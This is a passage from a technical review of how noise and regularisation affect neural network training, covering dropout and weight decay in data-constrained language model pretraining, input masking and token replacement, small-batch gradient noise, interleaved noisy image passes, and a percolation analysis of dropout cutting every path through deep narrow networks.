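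Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also found that dropout helped a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. In their experiments, though, no dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9 brought the ordinary model up to the level of the diffusion model. The two studies agree that dropout helps with repeated text but disagree on how much. Ni and colleagues also found that accuracy on such tests can keep improving after the held-out loss starts to rise, so a higher loss does not always mean a less capable model.

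Dropout's lead of 1.35 points over weight decay is weak evidence that a fixed penalty cannot replace noise. More than two thirds of the lead comes from a single test, Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Gao and colleagues also found that results kept improving up to a weight decay of 0.5, the strongest they tried. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the best value at 30 times standard practice, so a stronger penalty might have caught up with dropout.

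Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether noise adds anything to a well-tuned penalty. They trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay, with the learning rate and the number of passes also retuned, lowered the held-out loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding a second loss, computed on copies of the text with some tokens masked, lowered it only slightly further, to 3.40. The benefit of masking grew to about 0.03 in larger models, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. All of these models had dropout with δ = 0.1, so the experiment does not measure what dropout contributes. The results suggest that a simple penalty can provide most of the reduction in loss, with a small further gain from noise.

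### Is it the amount of information that matters?

If noise helps by removing information, the amount removed should largely determine the benefit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, provide data for a rough test. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens, and either masked some of the input tokens or replaced them with random ones. The lowest held-out losses were:

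| Noise on the input | Lowest loss | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% masked | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% replaced | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% replaced | 3.865 | 44 |

Masking erases tokens, and the network can see which ones are missing. Random replacement also hides which tokens are genuine. If 150,000 tokens are equally likely, each carries 17.2 bits. Masking 15% of the tokens in a text then removes 2.6 bits per token on average, and replacing 15% removes 3.2. The ranking at this rate fits the information view. But masking 30% removes 5.2 bits and replacing 30% removes about 6, and the network's losses at these two settings are also far apart, with a lower loss for replacement. The losses do not follow a single curve as more information is removed. Real tokens are not equally likely, but the type of noise clearly matters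 as well as its strength. Chen and colleagues suggest that replacement works better because the network must use the context to identify the wrong tokens.

Noise can also come from the updates. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens, tuning the other settings separately for each batch size. Held-out loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. Min considers the noisier gradients of smaller batches the likely reason for the improvement. With batches of 16, however, the network overfitted again. Min also tried to restore the benefit in large batches, including by adding structured noise to the gradients, but found no clear or consistent improvement. Wei and colleagues succeeded with added noise in much smaller networks, so the implicit effect of small batches may be harder to reproduce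 at this scale.

### Alternating clean and noisy images

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) switched noise on and off throughout training. In their main experiments, one pass with noisy images followed every five passes with clean ones. The noise was either Gaussian or impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright. To keep the updates stable, they rescaled the gradients in the noisy passes to 0.4 times their typical size in the last clean pass.

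They trained a convolutional network, WideResNet, from scratch on small photographs in 100 classes. They also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, the convolutional ResNet50 and a vision transformer, on photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives errors in per cent, averaged over five runs. The corrupted images are altered by effects such as blur or snow, and the shifted images are artistic renditions of familiar objects.

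| Network | Test images | No noise | Gaussian | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Clean | 25.7 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
| WideResNet | Corrupted | 52.6 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| ResNet50 | Clean | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| ResNet50 | Corrupted | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| ResNet50 | Shifted | 63.2 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Vision transformer | Clean | 20.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Vision transformer | Corrupted | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
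| Vision transformer | Shifted | 55.9 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

The gains are small on clean images and mostly larger on corrupted ones. On clean images, the vision transformer's gain with impulse noise is within the margin of error. Errors also fell when Wiemann and colleagues left out the corruptions that consist of noise, so the gains on corrupted images do not come only from familiarity with noise. Adding interleaved noise to other training methods usually helped too, but combining impulse noise with Cutout, which hides a patch of each image, raised the vision transformer's error on clean images from 19.9% to 20.3%.

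Wiemann and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to a penalty. They expand the loss around the clean image, as Bishop did, and find that Gaussian noise penalises curvature. Impulse noise also adds a term that depends on the slope of the loss, because it shifts pixels towards mid-grey on average. Lower sensitivity to small changes in the input would help with corrupted images.

They also argue that the noisy passes push the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss, which explains the benefit by the path of training rather than by a penalty. In one comparison, alternating noise gave better final accuracy than constant noise on both clean and noisy images. But constant noise of the same strength adds more noise in total, so a fairer test would include weaker constant noise. The results therefore fit the penalty view about as well as the view that random updates help training.

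### When dropout cuts every path

Dropout can also stop a network from learning. If it removes every unit in one hidden layer, the input can no longer affect the output. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, studied this problem with percolation theory, which began as a model of how a fluid flows through a porous material.

In a fully connected network with L hidden layers of W units, dropout removes a given layer completely with probability δᵂ. A path from input to output survives if every layer keeps at least one unit, which happens with probability

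(1 − δᵂ)ᴸ.

With δ = 0.5 and four units per layer, dropout removes every unit in a given layer with probability 1/16. With 20 such layers, a path from input to output survives with probability (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.28, so about 72% of the masks disconnect the input from the output. With 200 layers, only about one mask in 400,000 leaves a path.

A little extra width prevents this. As networks get deeper, the chance that a path survives approaches 1 if the width grows faster than the logarithm of the depth, and approaches 0 if it grows more slowly. At δ = 0.5, even a network with 1,000 hidden layers needs only 17 units per layer to keep the chance that no path survives below 1%.

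A cut is especially harmful in a network without biases whose activation functions give zero for an input of zero. Every activation after the missing layer is then zero, so the gradient is zero for the weights after the cut. No gradient passes back through the missing layer to the weights before it either, so the update changes no weights. Devlin and Sanders prove that the expected distance the weights move during training is at most a constant times the probability of a surviving path times the sum of the learning rates. The weights of a very deep and narrow network can therefore stay close to their starting values unless training is extremely long.

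When dropout cuts every path from input to output, a network with biases can still change its output, but it can learn only which labels are common, not how they depend on the input. Devlin and Sanders argue informally that this also harms training, but they leave open whether the problem occurs in practical networks. Such a cut is unlikely in layers with hundreds of units, and a connection that bypasses the dropped layer would prevent it.

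The factor (1 − δᵂ)ᴸ also appears in He, Yu and Goldfeld's information-theoretic bound on the generalisation gap, as the product of the contraction coefficients for L layers of W units. For dropout to halve this factor, half of the masks would have to cut the input off from the output completely.
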